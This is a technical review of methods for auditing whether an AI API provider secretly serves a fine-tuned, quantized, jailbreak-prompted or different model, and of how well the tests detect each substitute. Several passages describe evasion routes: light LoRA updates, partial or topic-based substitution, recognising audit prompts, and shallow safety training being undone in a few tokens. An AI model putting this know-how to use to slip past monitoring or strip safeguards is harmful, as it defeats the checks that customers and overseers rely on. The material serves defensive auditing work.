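Safety training often affects mainly the opening of an answer. Once an answer has started, the original model often continues it much as a model without safety training would. Qi, Panda and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model continued harmfully 42.1% of the time, rising to 57.0% with 40 tokens.

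Fine-tuning undoes safety training mainly in the first few tokens of the response. After training on the 100 harmful examples, the KL divergence from the original model on harmful requests was much larger for these tokens than for later ones. The loss and gradients were also largest there. To test whether changes to these tokens caused the loss of safety, the researchers penalized moving away from the original probabilities, strongly for the first five tokens and weakly for the rest. The harmful response rate after training was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. A weak penalty on every token gave 86.2%, so the reduction came mainly from the strong penalty on the first five tokens.

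*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) explains this mathematically. When the preceding text largely determines the next token, the probabilities of later tokens respond only weakly to changes in the weights, so a training step mainly affects the opening. *SafeCOMM* (2025) compared three models fine-tuned on telecommunications data with their versions from before safety training. On unsafe requests, each fine-tuned model differed sharply from its earlier version in the first few tokens and then quickly converged with it, so whatever safety remained was in the opening.

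With newer safety training, the difference can appear later in the output. The method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed unsafe tokens throughout the answer, and at positions 20 to 100 it suppressed them 2.7 times as much on average as a standard method. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the request in writing before deciding how to respond. The model's divergence from an unaligned version extends through the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. If a provider fine-tuned away the safety of such a model, the tokens that best reveal the change might come later than in Llama 2, although neither paper tested this.

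### What an audit of 30 to 50 tokens can see

Zhu and colleagues stopped responses after 30 tokens, and Gao and colleagues used up to 50 in their main tests. As with hidden jailbreak prompts, a short limit helps if the change is in the opening of the response, because later tokens dilute it in the log-rank score. If the change is spread evenly, a longer response is better because random variation between tokens averages out.

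As a hypothetical example, suppose one fine-tuned model adds a total of 6 to the log-ranks of its first few tokens, while another adds 0.05 to the log-rank of every token. If log-ranks vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.6, the average log-rank has a standard deviation of about 0.11 over 30 tokens and 0.035 over 300.

| Position of the change | Shift in score ÷ chance variation, 30 tokens | Shift in score ÷ chance variation, 300 tokens |
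|---|---|---|
| In the opening | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Spread evenly | 0.5 | 1.4 |

The MMD test is sensitive to how the outputs line up position by position, so a model that differs only in omitting the opening "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" could lose most of its matches with the reference model.

However, most measurements by position come from harmful requests, where fine-tuning can remove a refusal. On an ordinary question, the opening may change because the stock phrase disappears, but there is less evidence that the rest of the answer stays the same. Qi, Panda and colleagues found large gradients on early tokens with harmless data, but these gradients don't measure how much the final output differs at each position. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) counted the tokens for which a model kept its preferences from before safety training. On benign prompts,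 the count fell only from 30 in the first three positions to 25 after position 15. This is a different measure from KL, but it shows no sharp break after the opening.

Other kinds of training can leave most of an answer nearly unchanged. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) studied models after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of training it to imitate examples. On competition mathematics, more than 83% of token positions barely changed in one model, and more than 98% in another. If the changed positions were spread evenly, a 30-token sample would contain at most about five from the first model and usually none from the second.

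### Do harmful examples change ordinary answers more?

The loss formula is the same for harmful and benign examples. A harmful answer produces large gradients because a safety-trained model assigns it a very low probability, but a harmless answer in an unfamiliar format can do the same. A few training steps on harmful examples might therefore change answers about cooking less than a long training run on terse database queries would.

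Fine-tuning on harmful examples usually weakens a model's refusals more than fine-tuning on benign ones. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that training on school mathematics weakened refusals substantially in two models, but less than direct harmful training did. The effect also varies among benign datasets. *DataShield* (2026) ranked benign examples by their risk of weakening safety, and models trained on the low-risk examples diverged only minimally from the original on harmful requests, as measured by KL divergence.

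For ordinary questions, the best available comparison is between the models Domingues and colleagues trained on harmful datasets and their benign controls. For 12 of the 13 datasets, they trained a second model on the same prompts with good answers, using the same settings. These controls showed almost no increase in bad behaviour, so the content of the training answers affected the direction of the change. But the wording or length of the controls' output could still have changed as much as that of the harmful models, and an equality test would detect that too.

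No published study appears to have measured the KL divergence of matched harmful and benign fine-tunes on everyday prompts, so there is no SFT figure to compare with Young's first-token values of 0.02 to 0.1 nats for selected refusal-removal edits. An auditor needs the divergence from the chat model the provider claims to serve, but papers that measure KL after fine-tuning often use a different baseline. For example, *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) compares fine-tuned models with the pre-trained Llama 3 8B, using only the ten most likely first tokens. Without measurements against the chat model, there is no good reason to assume that a harmful fine-tune is easier to detect with ordinary questions than a benign one.

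## Do audits detect supervised fine-tuning?

Researchers have detected fine-tuned models in several experiments, often after very little training. Tests that use only ordinary text have succeeded after one pass through 500 to 1,000 examples, and two methods that are more sensitive have detected a single training step. Results on LoRA fine-tuning are less consistent. Zhu and colleagues detected it early in training, while Chauvin and colleagues found it hard to detect with every method they tried. Most of this disagreement comes from how much each experiment's training changed the weights.

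### The rank-based test on benign and harmful training

Zhu and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune two copies each of Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, one on 500 examples of everyday instructions from Alpaca and the other on 500 harmful questions and answers from BeaverTails. Training made five passes through the data with 32 examples per step, so each pass took 16 steps and the full run took 80. They measured the power AUC of RUT, MMD and KS at successive points in training, with the usual budget of 100 calls.

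RUT detected the change within the first pass. It had a higher power AUC than the other two tests for both models and both datasets, and all three tests improved as training continued. The audit questions again came from WildChat and had no special connection to the training data, so an auditor may detect a model trained on harmful answers without asking it anything dangerous.

Zhu and colleagues plotted these results as curves but drew no conclusion about whether harmful training was easier to detect than benign training. A difference between the two curves would be hard to interpret, because the datasets probably differ in answer length and style as well as harmfulness. Matched pairs like those Domingues and colleagues trained would allow a fairer comparison, but nobody appears to have run an equality test on such a pair.

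The experiment does have one advantage over those described below, because it covers a provider who uses the fine-tuned model for only some requests. In the others, the changed model answered every request.

### Training on code and testing on Wikipedia

A provider might hope to hide a fine-tuned model by training it on a subject auditors are unlikely to ask about. Gao and colleagues tested a similar case by fully fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples of either Wikipedia passages or programming tasks. They then audited both versions with the MMD test on different Wikipedia passages.

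One pass through the data took 42 steps of about 24 examples each, at a learning rate of 0.000001, a hundredth of the rate that Zhu and colleagues used. After this pass, the test's power exceeded 50% against both versions. Power was higher, and rose sooner, for the version trained on Wikipedia, but training on code also changed how the model continued encyclopedia articles. This fits the previous section's explanation that the model uses the same weights for every prompt.

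With power just above 50%, an audit would still miss the change almost half the time. These tests also compared tokens, and the MMD test is much weaker when it has to compare characters. An audit of a real endpoint would therefore probably detect such light fine-tuning less often, unless the auditor collected more than ten responses per prompt.

### Tracking log-probabilities

The test that Chauvin and colleagues used to detect deleted weights also works on fine-tuning. They call it log-probability tracking, and its full procedure is as follows:

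1. Send the single letter "x" ten times to each of the two versions being compared. Each time, ask for one token of output and the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens.
2. A token may appear in some of the returned lists but not in others. Where it's missing, use the lowest log-probability in that list, since the missing value can't be higher.
3. For each version, average every token's ten log-probabilities.
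4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all tokens. This is the test statistic.
5. Use a permutation test on the twenty readings to get a p-value.

The ten repetitions are necessary because log-probabilities fluctuate even when the model hasn't changed. A server processes many customers' requests together, and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the calculations. Successive requests may also go to different processors. Chauvin and colleagues simulated this fluctuation in the laboratory by mixing their test prompts with random traffic.

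In the earlier toy model, comparing log-probabilities is much more sensitive than comparing text. Suppose fine-tuning moves the probabilities of "Sorry", "Sure" and "Well" from 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 to 0.65, 0.26 and 0.09. By the 3/KL rule of thumb, even an ideal test would need about 5,000 one-token answers to detect this change from text. The log-probability of "Sorry" falls by 0.023 and that of "Sure" rises by 0.059, so the statistic, the mean absolute change across the three words, is about 0.027. If single readings fluctuate by about 0.01, two averages of ten readings from the same model would typically differ by only 0.004, so ten readings from each version would be enough to detect the change.

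### What TinyChange measured

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to compare detection methods on small changes. It makes 58 altered versions of a model, in steps that roughly double the size of the change. That spacing implies ten versions from full fine-tuning and ten from LoRA, each trained for between 1 and 512 steps. The other 38 have deleted weights or added noise.

The fine-tuning was deliberately hard to detect. Each step used a single example, and the learning rate was 0.000001. The examples paired real users' questions with GPT-4's answers, which might be much like the answers modern chat models would give. Even so, log-probability tracking could detect one step of full fine-tuning. The choice of prompt hardly mattered, since prompts of up to 33 tokens improved the average ROC AUC by only about 0.01 over the one-letter prompt "x".

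The overall ROC AUCs mentioned earlier, 0.915 for log-probability tracking and 0.670 for MMD, are averages over all 58 versions of five models. Only about a third of those versions were fine-tuned, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much better one method is at detecting fine-tuning. For example, a third method compared two versions' accuracy on each of 100 multiple-choice questions about abstract algebra. Its overall ROC AUC was 0.878, well above MMD's, but it performed worse than MMD in a later experiment that looked only at fine-tuning.

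Chauvin and colleagues estimate that hourly sampling at GPT-4.1's prices would cost $0.14 a year with log-probability tracking and $146 with MMD. These figures cover one new answer per prompt each hour, whereas a complete test needs ten from each version. Based on their token counts, a complete one-off comparison would cost about 0.03 cents with log-probability tracking and 33 cents with MMD. The price therefore matters much more to someone monitoring hundreds of endpoints than to a customer checking one.

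Availability is the bigger limitation. Fewer than a quarter of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues reached through OpenRouter returned log-probabilities, and those that did gave values for 5 to 20 tokens. Providers can also make the method less convenient. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which made one-token requests impossible there.

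### Border inputs

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) introduces Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), a method that achieves similar sensitivity from text alone. It uses border inputs, which are prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied.

Suppose that only two tokens matter and that their logits differ by a gap g. At temperature T, the probability of the token with the higher logit is

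p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

If the tokens are tied, g is zero and each has a probability of 50% at any temperature. The table shows the effect of fine-tuning that increases the gap by 0.01, starting either from a tie or from a gap of 1.

| Temperature | Starting from a tie | Starting from a gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% to 50.25% | 73.1% to 73.3% |
| 0.1 | 50% to 52.5% | 99.995% to 99.996% |
| 0.01 | 50% to 73.1% | no visible change |
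| 0.001 | 50% to 99.995% | no visible change |

At a very low temperature, the model's answers to the tied prompt are evenly split before fine-tuning and almost always the same afterward. Its answer to the other prompt doesn't change, so that prompt can't be used to detect the fine-tuning.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues prove a general version of this for small changes. In the two-token case, the evidence per answer is approximately

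p × (1 − p) × (change in g)² / T²

As the temperature T approaches zero, p × (1 − p) stays at 1/4 for a tied prompt, so dividing by T² makes the evidence grow without limit. For any other prompt, p × (1 − p) shrinks exponentially, faster than T², so the evidence disappears. In the example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01 gives a tied prompt about 10,000 times as much evidence per answer.

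Exact ties should almost never occur between real numbers, but computers round logits to a limited number of digits. In one common 16-bit format, values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so two close logits can easily round to the same value. When the top two logits tie, small fluctuations on a busy server determine which token is chosen, so identical requests can get different answers even at a temperature of zero.

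This makes ties easy to search for. The auditor sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. Sending each prompt three times takes the fewest queries per tie found, unless over three-quarters of the prompts are tied. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues tried 20,000 prompts on each of nine models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters and found between 105 and 1,182 border inputs per model.

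The auditor then chooses five border inputs and records 50 answers to each. Each later check needs only three answers per input. The test compares the two sets of answers by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the tokens' shares. If an even tie has collapsed to one token, the distance is about 0.5. An intact tie also gives three identical answers a quarter of the time, so one input is weak evidence, but the chance of this happening on all five is only about 1 in 1,000.

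B3IT detected a single step of fine-tuning with a ROC AUC of 0.87, averaged over the nine models. That figure excludes LoRA, which the paper covers in an appendix. Across all the kinds of change, B3IT reached 0.90 for about $2.20 a year with hourly checks. The next-best text-only method, MMD at temperature zero, scored 0.61 at that price and 0.88 at $67 a year.

The $2.20 pays for a complete check every hour, with 15 new answers each time. Log-probability tracking with ten new readings an hour would cost about $1.40 a year, not $0.14. The two methods are therefore about equally cheap, and B3IT can be used with far more endpoints. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues tried up to 2,000 prompts on each of 131 commercial endpoints and found at least one border input on 76% of them and at least five on 69%. They chose inexpensive endpoints, so these shares may not hold for the whole market.

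### Why the LoRA results differ

Chauvin and colleagues give a geometric reason why LoRA was hard to detect in TinyChange. A full update can change a weight matrix in any direction, while a rank-8 LoRA update can change it in only eight. If LoRA learns the best approximation of the full update within that limit, its update is always smaller. They measured the distance between the original and fine-tuned versions of the smallest model, Qwen2.5 0.5B.

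| Training steps | Distance moved, LoRA | Distance moved, full fine-tuning | Full ÷ LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000000043 | 0.000013 | about 3,000 |
| 16 | 0.000000095 | 0.00013 | about 1,400 |
| 256 | 0.000014 | 0.0035 | 250 |

After 256 steps, LoRA had moved the model about as far as one step of full fine-tuning, so the LoRA versions in TinyChange were much closer to the original than one would expect from the number of training steps.

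The rank explains only part of this, and the learning rate probably matters more. A common training algorithm, AdamW, changes each trained number by roughly the learning rate at every step. In full fine-tuning, those numbers are the weights themselves. LoRA instead adds s × B × A to each weight matrix, and B starts at zero. Early in training, the change to a typical weight is therefore at most about

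learning rate × steps × s × √r × a

where r is the rank and a is the typical size of the numbers in A. With the usual starting values, a is about 0.01 for a matrix with 4,096 columns. The next table applies this estimate to all three experiments.

| Experiment | Learning rate | Steps | Estimated change per weight, in millionths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, LoRA, one pass | 0.0001 | 16 | 32 |
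| Zhu and colleagues, LoRA, five passes | 0.0001 | 80 | 160 |
| Gao and colleagues, full, one pass | 0.000001 | 42 | 42 |
| TinyChange, full, shortest | 0.000001 | 1 | 1 |
| TinyChange, full, longest | 0.000001 | 512 | 512 |
| TinyChange, LoRA, shortest | 0.000001 | 1 | 0.03 |
| TinyChange, LoRA, longest | 0.000001 | 512 | 14 |

The two fine-tunes that text tests detected after one pass changed the weights by similar amounts, an estimated 32 and 42 millionths, even though one used LoRA and the other changed every weight. The estimated change is smaller for every LoRA version in TinyChange. For the same number of steps, Zhu and colleagues' settings move a weight about 70 times as far as TinyChange's LoRA settings do. Their higher learning rate multiplies the movement by 100 and their higher rank by only about 2.8, while their smaller scaling factor s divides it by four.

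These are rough upper limits, because successive steps partly cancel out. They probably cancel more in TinyChange, where each step follows a single example, than in the other two experiments, where each step averages over a few dozen. The estimate also doesn't explain the full gap that Chauvin and colleagues measured after one step. Rounding may explain some of the rest, because they trained in a 16-bit format with two or three significant digits, and merging a very small LoRA update into weights stored in that format can leave most of those weights unchanged.

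The size of the update also can't be the only factor, since updates of the same size can change the output by different amounts depending on their direction, which the training data influences. Gao and colleagues' test had more power when the training text resembled the test prompts. TinyChange used answers close to what a chat model might write anyway, while fine-tuning on BeaverTails trained safety-trained models to give answers they would normally refuse to give. The experiments changed the data and the training settings together, so they don't show how much each contributed.

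LoRA is therefore not a reliable way to avoid detection. A provider could keep the learning rate low enough to escape an audit, but a model that has changed so little may not behave differently either. Chauvin and colleagues didn't measure how their LoRA versions behaved, so it is still unclear whether one can be both useful to a dishonest provider and undetectable.

### Fine-tuned models that could still pass

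Log-probability tracking and B3IT were designed to detect changes over time, so, like Prompt Detective, they would miss a substitute that the provider served from the beginning. An auditor could instead use a local copy of the claimed model as the reference, but these methods are so sensitive that differences in software and hardware make the comparison risky.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues compared border inputs across endpoints that offered the same model through different providers. The odds that a prompt was a border input at one provider were 2.4 times as high if it was one at another. For endpoints with different models, the ratio was 1.07, which indicates almost no relationship. A ratio of 2.4 is clearly above chance but far too low for an auditor to assume that a border input found on a local copy will also be one at an honest provider. If the substitute has been there from the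 start, RUT or MMD with a local copy is the better choice, although both can miss very small changes.

Partial substitution also weakens the two sensitive methods. If the fine-tuned toy model answers one request in ten, the average log-probability of "Sure" shifts by 0.006 instead of 0.059, which is hard to distinguish from normal fluctuation. An auditor could look for single readings far from the others, but the published test compares only averages. Even if the fine-tuned model always gave the same answer to a border input, the answers overall would split about 55% to 45%, and three answers per prompt couldn't distinguish that from an even split.

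The test prompts are also easy to recognise, because few customers send the letter "x" every hour and ask for a single token. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could identify such requests and answer them consistently, but argue that this might create inconsistencies elsewhere and would damage the provider's reputation if discovered.

A more serious gap in the evidence is that nobody appears to have published an experiment on whether audits detect short harmful fine-tunes, though one would be simple to run. Qi, Panda and colleagues found that six training steps were enough to make Llama 2 answer most harmful requests. The earliest published detections with RUT and MMD came after one pass through the training data, which took 16 and 42 steps. The number of steps alone doesn't show how much a model has changed, so a test of its output text might still detect the six-step model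 easily.

The same is true of models with a hidden trigger, such as the version of GPT-3.5 that responded to three made-up words. Gao and colleagues' result on code suggests that such training would still leave traces in answers to unrelated prompts. If so, an equality test could detect the change even if the auditor never found the three words.

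## Are these variants easier to detect than a quantized copy or a different model?

In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, hidden jailbreak prompts were much easier to detect than quantized copies, and no test detected two of the three 8-bit copies. A different model is usually easy to detect too, unless it is a close relative of the claimed one. How easy a fine-tuned model is to detect depends on how much training it has had, because its output moves further from the original as training continues. These comparisons assume that the provider substitutes the model on randomly chosen requests. If the provider chooses requests by topic, an audit on other topics can miss even a substitute that would otherwise be easy to detect.

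### Quantized copies

Zhu and colleagues compared three small models with their 4-bit and 8-bit copies, using everyday questions and the usual budget of 100 calls. The table gives each test's power AUC. The last column converts RUT's figure into the simplified threshold, the share of requests at which detection begins.

| Copy | RUT | MMD | KS | RUT's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 | 0.474 | 38% |
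| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 | 0.330 | 44% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 | 0.017 | 64% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 | 0.005 | 91% |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 | 0.006 | never |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 | 0.001 | never |

A score of 0.049 is at chance level, so RUT flagged the 8-bit copies of Mistral and Gemma no more often than it would flag the genuine models. The power AUC averages over all substitution rates up to 100%, so a provider could probably serve either copy on every request and still pass.

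MMD scored higher than RUT on the 8-bit copies of Llama and Mistral, but the lead may not mean much. In the hardware check described earlier, MMD wrongly flagged 8–14% of honest endpoints, and that error rate is enough to produce most of its scores on those two copies.

Gao and colleagues tested more models with their larger budget of 250 responses. Their copies answered every request, and the MMD test compared tokens, so the figures below are plain power and can't be compared with the power AUC above.

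| Model | Power, 4-bit copy | Power, 8-bit copy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 12% | 6% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 63% | 24% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% |
| Llama 3 8B | 93% | 79% |
| OLMo 7B | 99% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 100% |

Changes to Gemma were the hardest to detect in both studies, even though the studies used different tests and prompts. Neither paper explains why. One possibility is that Gemma puts nearly all the probability on the most likely token, so a small error in the logits rarely changes its output.

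Some of the high figures for 4-bit copies may be due to badly made copies. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, Llama 3.1 8B solved 67% of the problems at full precision and none as a 4-bit copy. Gao and colleagues describe some of that copy's answers as nonsense, such as a word followed by a row of exclamation marks. A well-made 4-bit copy usually keeps most of a model's ability, and a provider that wanted to keep its customers would be unlikely to serve this one. The 100% in the table is therefore weak evidence of how detectable a well-made 4-bit copy would be.

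The 8-bit results for the two 70-billion-parameter models are also odd, since 8-bit quantization was nearly undetectable in Llama 3.1 8B. Gao and colleagues note that the effect of quantization varies even within a model family, but they don't give a cause. An auditor therefore can't tell from the number of bits alone whether a copy is detectable. If the model's weights are open, the auditor can easily find out in advance by making the quantized copy and running the test on it.

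### A different model

To test full replacement, Zhu and colleagues used five models with 2 to 11 billion parameters: two from the Llama 3.2 family, two from Gemma 2, and Mistral 7B. They substituted each model for each of the others, which gives 20 pairings, and also compared each model with itself to check for false alarms. RUT consistently had the highest power AUC of the three tests.

Gao and colleagues give a clearer picture of which replacements are hard to detect. They took five models as the claimed model and tried up to 13 models as the substitute, including five of OpenAI's closed ones. Even with the weaker character comparison, the test detected every replacement from another family 100% of the time. Its only failures were within the Llama family:

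| Claimed model | Llama 3 8B served | Llama 3.1 8B served | Llama 3 70B served | Llama 3.1 70B served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | – | 83% | 99% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | – | 100% | 75% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98% | 100% | – | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95% | 53% | 89% | – |

Gao and colleagues report power of about 75% for two of these pairs, but the worst result matters more to a customer. The test missed the swap from Llama 3.1 70B to Llama 3.1 8B almost half the time. That swap is an obvious choice for a provider who bills for the 70B model and wants to save money, since the 8B model is cheaper and comes from the same release.

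With the same character comparison, the test detected a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 70B every time and an 8-bit copy 99% of the time. For this model, the quantized copies were easier to detect than a model with about a ninth of the parameters, which is the reverse of the usual order. An auditor who suspects the smaller model is being served could also test for it with a hard exam, on which it would do worse.

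Related models are hard to tell apart because training seems to shape a model's wording more than its size does. Gao and colleagues estimated the distances between 13 models, using 100 responses per prompt from each. They found that models from the same family were usually close together, while models of similar size often weren't, and they suggest that training data is the reason. OpenAI's models were a partial exception, since a GPT-4 preview was far from GPT-3.5 Turbo.

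Fine-tuned and refusal-free models start from the claimed model's own weights, so they are more closely related to it than any of the other Llama models in the table. A test's ability to always distinguish Llama from Gemma is therefore not evidence that it can distinguish Llama from a lightly edited Llama.

### The order within one study

The study by Zhu and colleagues is the best basis for ranking the substitutes by ease of detection, because it used the same budget, questions and sampling settings for each one.

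| Place | Substitute | RUT's power AUC | What could change its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Hidden jailbreak prompt | 0.858–0.895 | All three prompts were theatrical; a short, plain one might rank lower |
| Top, in most pairings | Full replacement | Above MMD and KS across the pairings | A sibling of the claimed model might rank lower |
| Varies | Supervised fine-tuning | Rises as training continues | Length of training, learning rate and data |
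| Middle | 4-bit copy | 0.392–0.642 | The model and how well the provider made the copy |
| Bottom | 8-bit copy | 0.049–0.132 | The model |
| No place | Refusal removal | Not tested | For a careful edit, mainly the choice of questions |

The gap between jailbreak prompts and quantized copies is too large to be explained by Zhu and colleagues' choice of models. Mistral scored about 0.89 with each of the three jailbreak prompts, 0.586 as a 4-bit copy and 0.049 as an 8-bit copy. Gemma's scores fell in the same order.

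We can't tell from the ranking whether the jailbreak prompts or full replacement with a different model changes the output more. The jailbreak prompts already scored close to the maximum for an audit of 100 questions, so a different model could hardly score higher.

How easily a fine-tuned model can be detected depends on how much it has been trained. Before the first training step, it is identical to the original, so a test would do no better than chance. As training continues, it becomes easier to detect than the 8-bit copies and, with enough training, presumably easier than the 4-bit ones too. When this happens depends on the training settings and the data.

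A lightly fine-tuned model may be harder to detect than a quantized copy. In Gao and colleagues' experiments with Llama 3 8B, their test's power was over 50% after one pass of fine-tuning, compared with 93% for the 4-bit copy and 79% for the 8-bit one.

Neither study tested refusal removal, so the ranking doesn't include it. The earlier estimates suggest that a careful edit would be relatively hard to detect in an audit that uses everyday questions, but among the easiest changes to detect in one that uses questions the claimed model refuses.

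### Why rounding is harder to detect than a hidden prompt

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest of a few permitted values. Suppose the weights lie between −1 and 1 and the permitted values are evenly spaced. With 4 bits there are 16 values, 0.133 apart, so rounding changes a weight by at most 0.067. With 8 bits there are 256 values, 0.0078 apart, so the largest change is 0.0039, about 17 times smaller. Real formats space the values less evenly, but the difference between 4 and 8 bits is similar.

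These errors are roughly as likely to be positive as negative, so they partly cancel when the model adds up thousands of products to compute a logit. In a sum of 4,096 terms, errors with random signs add up to about 64 times a typical error (the square root of 4,096), compared with 4,096 times if they all had the same sign.

Opposite shifts on different questions also cancel in RUT, because the test pools ranks from many questions. The toy model answers "Sorry", "Sure" or "Well" with probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Suppose that a substitute says "Sorry" with probability 0.765 and "Sure" with 0.145 on half the questions, and 0.565 and 0.345 on the other half. These average to the claimed model's 0.665 and 0.245, so the pooled ranks are uniform and RUT would pass the substitute however many questions the auditor sent. MMD would not have this problem, because it squares the difference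 on each question before averaging.

This may be why RUT's advantage over MMD was smaller for some quantized copies than for jailbreak prompts. The two tests were only 0.017 apart on the 4-bit Llama. But this explanation can't be complete, since RUT led by 0.178 on the 4-bit Gemma.

Random errors do shift the output slightly in one direction, because they tend to lower the probability of the model's first choice. Suppose "Sorry" has a probability of 0.665, and an error raises its logit by 1 on half the questions and lowers it by 1 on the rest. The probability becomes 0.844 on the first half and 0.422 on the second, for an average of 0.633, which is 3.2 percentage points below the original. With errors half as large, the average falls by only 0.9 points. This shift, which is the part of the damage that RUT can pool, therefore shrinks faster than the errors themselves. That fits the steep drop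 in RUT's scores from 4-bit to 8-bit copies.

A theatrical jailbreak prompt, by contrast, gives the answers a character's voice, which makes them more unusual across questions. The ranks therefore cluster at the same end of the scale, and pooling them strengthens the evidence. A different model also has habits that appear whatever the question, such as a frequent opening phrase. If its writing is more predictable than the claimed model's, the ranks fall instead of rising, but they still tend to shift in the same direction.

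The contrast is clearest with KS, which detects only large shifts. Its power AUC was about 0.87 for most of the jailbreak prompts and 0.017 for the 4-bit Gemma.

### The choice of questions

Zhu and colleagues also compared quantized copies with their originals on coding and mathematics prompts. They report that RUT again did better than MMD and KS, so the advantage of ranking answers question by question isn't limited to the everyday prompts from WildChat.

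Gao and colleagues measured how much the subject matters, keeping the model and the number of responses per prompt the same. Their figures for Llama 3 8B, again with the token comparison, vary widely:

| Prompts | Power, 4-bit copy | Power, 8-bit copy |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia in English | 49% | 11% |
| Wikipedia in German | 71% | 27% |
| Wikipedia in Russian | 71% | 24% |
| Wikipedia in French | 100% | 100% |
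| Wikipedia in Spanish | 100% | 100% |
| Wikipedia, all five languages | 93% | 79% |
| Programming tasks (HumanEval) | 100% | 32% |
| Wikipedia mixed with chat requests | 100% | 10% |

An audit with English passages would probably pass an 8-bit copy that an audit in French would always flag. Gao and colleagues don't explain the differences between languages. French and Spanish resemble each other more than either resembles German or Russian, so the result could be specific to how this model handles those two languages. The researchers also didn't find that open-ended, creative requests were the hardest to test, though they had expected this because the answers vary more.

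A ranking based on English conversations may therefore not hold for another subject or language. An auditor with a local copy could choose the most revealing questions in advance, as suggested earlier for jailbreak prompts. This would work for a 4-bit copy or a published refusal-free model, but less well for a private fine-tune, because the auditor doesn't know its training data.

### What partial substitution costs the auditor

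Suppose that a provider sends a random share q of requests to the substitute. An answer from the claimed model has a uniformly distributed rank, so the chance that its rank is below u is simply u. For an answer from the substitute, call that chance A(u). The endpoint mixes the two, so across all requests the chance is

F(u) = (1 − q) × u + q × A(u)

Subtracting u leaves the deviation from uniform ranks:

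F(u) − u = q × (A(u) − u)

The Cramér–von Mises distance d² depends on the square of this deviation, so it shrinks in proportion to q². The number of prompts needed is proportional to 1/d², which gives

prompts needed at rate q = prompts needed at full substitution ÷ q²

A substitute that takes 20 prompts to detect when it answers every request takes 80 when it answers 50% of them and 2,000 when it answers 10%. This is because the number of substituted answers grows in proportion to the size of the audit, while the random variation among genuine answers grows only with the square root of that size. MMD follows the same rule, since it is also a squared difference between two distributions.

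The rule turns the thresholds from 100-call audits into rough estimates for other substitution rates. The table gives the number of prompts RUT would need to detect each of three tested substitutes about half the time. Zhu and colleagues didn't run audits of these sizes.

| Share of requests substituted | Dan jailbreak prompt on Mistral | 4-bit Mistral | 4-bit Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | a few | 19 | 41 |
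| 50% | a few | 76 | 160 |
| 10% | 120 | 1,900 | 4,100 |
| 5% | 490 | 7,600 | 16,000 |
| 1% | 12,000 | 190,000 | 410,000 |

Each prompt also needs 100 answers from the local copy, so an audit looking for a 4-bit Mistral at a rate of 10% would need 190,000 local answers. Each answer is only 30 tokens long, so generating that many would be feasible for a company but a nuisance for an individual customer. At a rate of 1%, the audit would need 19 million local answers.

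If a provider substitutes a model to save money, cutting the share of requests it substitutes from 100% to 10% makes the audit needed to detect it a hundred times larger, but also gives up nine-tenths of the saving. A provider intent on sabotage doesn't face this trade-off, because a few altered answers may be enough to do the damage.

An auditor can sometimes detect a substitute with fewer queries than the 1/q² rule predicts if the substitute's answers are extremely unlikely under the claimed model. RUT doesn't make full use of such answers because it gives the same top rank to an answer slightly more unusual than all 100 reference answers and to one the claimed model would essentially never write.

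An audit could instead count how many of the endpoint's answers are more unusual than every reference answer. With an honest endpoint, this happens about once in 101 questions, so an audit of 100 questions would find one such answer on average, and four or more only about 2% of the time. If the provider adds a jailbreak prompt to 5% of requests, and the prompt makes every affected answer this unusual, the audit would find about six on average, and at least four about 85% of the time. RUT's statistic would average about 0.26, well below the cut-off of 0.46.

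Counting strange answers works here because a few are enough, even among many ordinary ones. It would help little against a quantized copy, whose answers mostly look like the claimed model's. Neither study tried this method, and the calculation assumes that the local copy behaves exactly like an honest endpoint. If a formatting difference made ordinary answers look unusual, it would cause false alarms.

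### Substitution by topic

A provider can decide which requests go to the substitute model based on the prompt and on earlier requests. Zhu and colleagues' definition of a dishonest endpoint allows for this, but their experiments varied only a single overall substitution rate.

With a rate q(x) that depends on the prompt x, the deviation of the pooled ranks becomes an average over the audit's prompts:

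F(u) − u = average of q(x) × (Aₓ(u) − u)

where Aₓ(u) is the chance that the substitute's answer to prompt x ranks below u. If q(x) is zero for every prompt in the audit, so is the deviation. The endpoint's answers then come from the claimed model, and the audit has no more power than its false-alarm rate. More prompts of the same kind wouldn't help, and neither would a better statistic, log-probabilities or longer answers, because the auditor never receives a single word from the substitute.

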